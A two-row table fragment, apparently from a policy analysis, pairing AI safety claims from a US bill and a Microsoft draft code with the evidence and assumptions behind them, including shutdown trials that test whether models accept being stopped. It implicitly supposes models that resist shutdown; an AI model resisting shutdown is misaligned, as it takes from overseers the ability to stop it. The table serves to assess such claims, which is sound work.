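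| A system lacks "precursor" traits (US bill) | Absence of listed traits | Determined attempts by outside testers to bring the traits out | That people can stop a system without them |
| Models accept shutdown (Microsoft's draft code) | Corrigibility | Shutdown trials with a strong incentive to continue | That people will order the shutdown in time |
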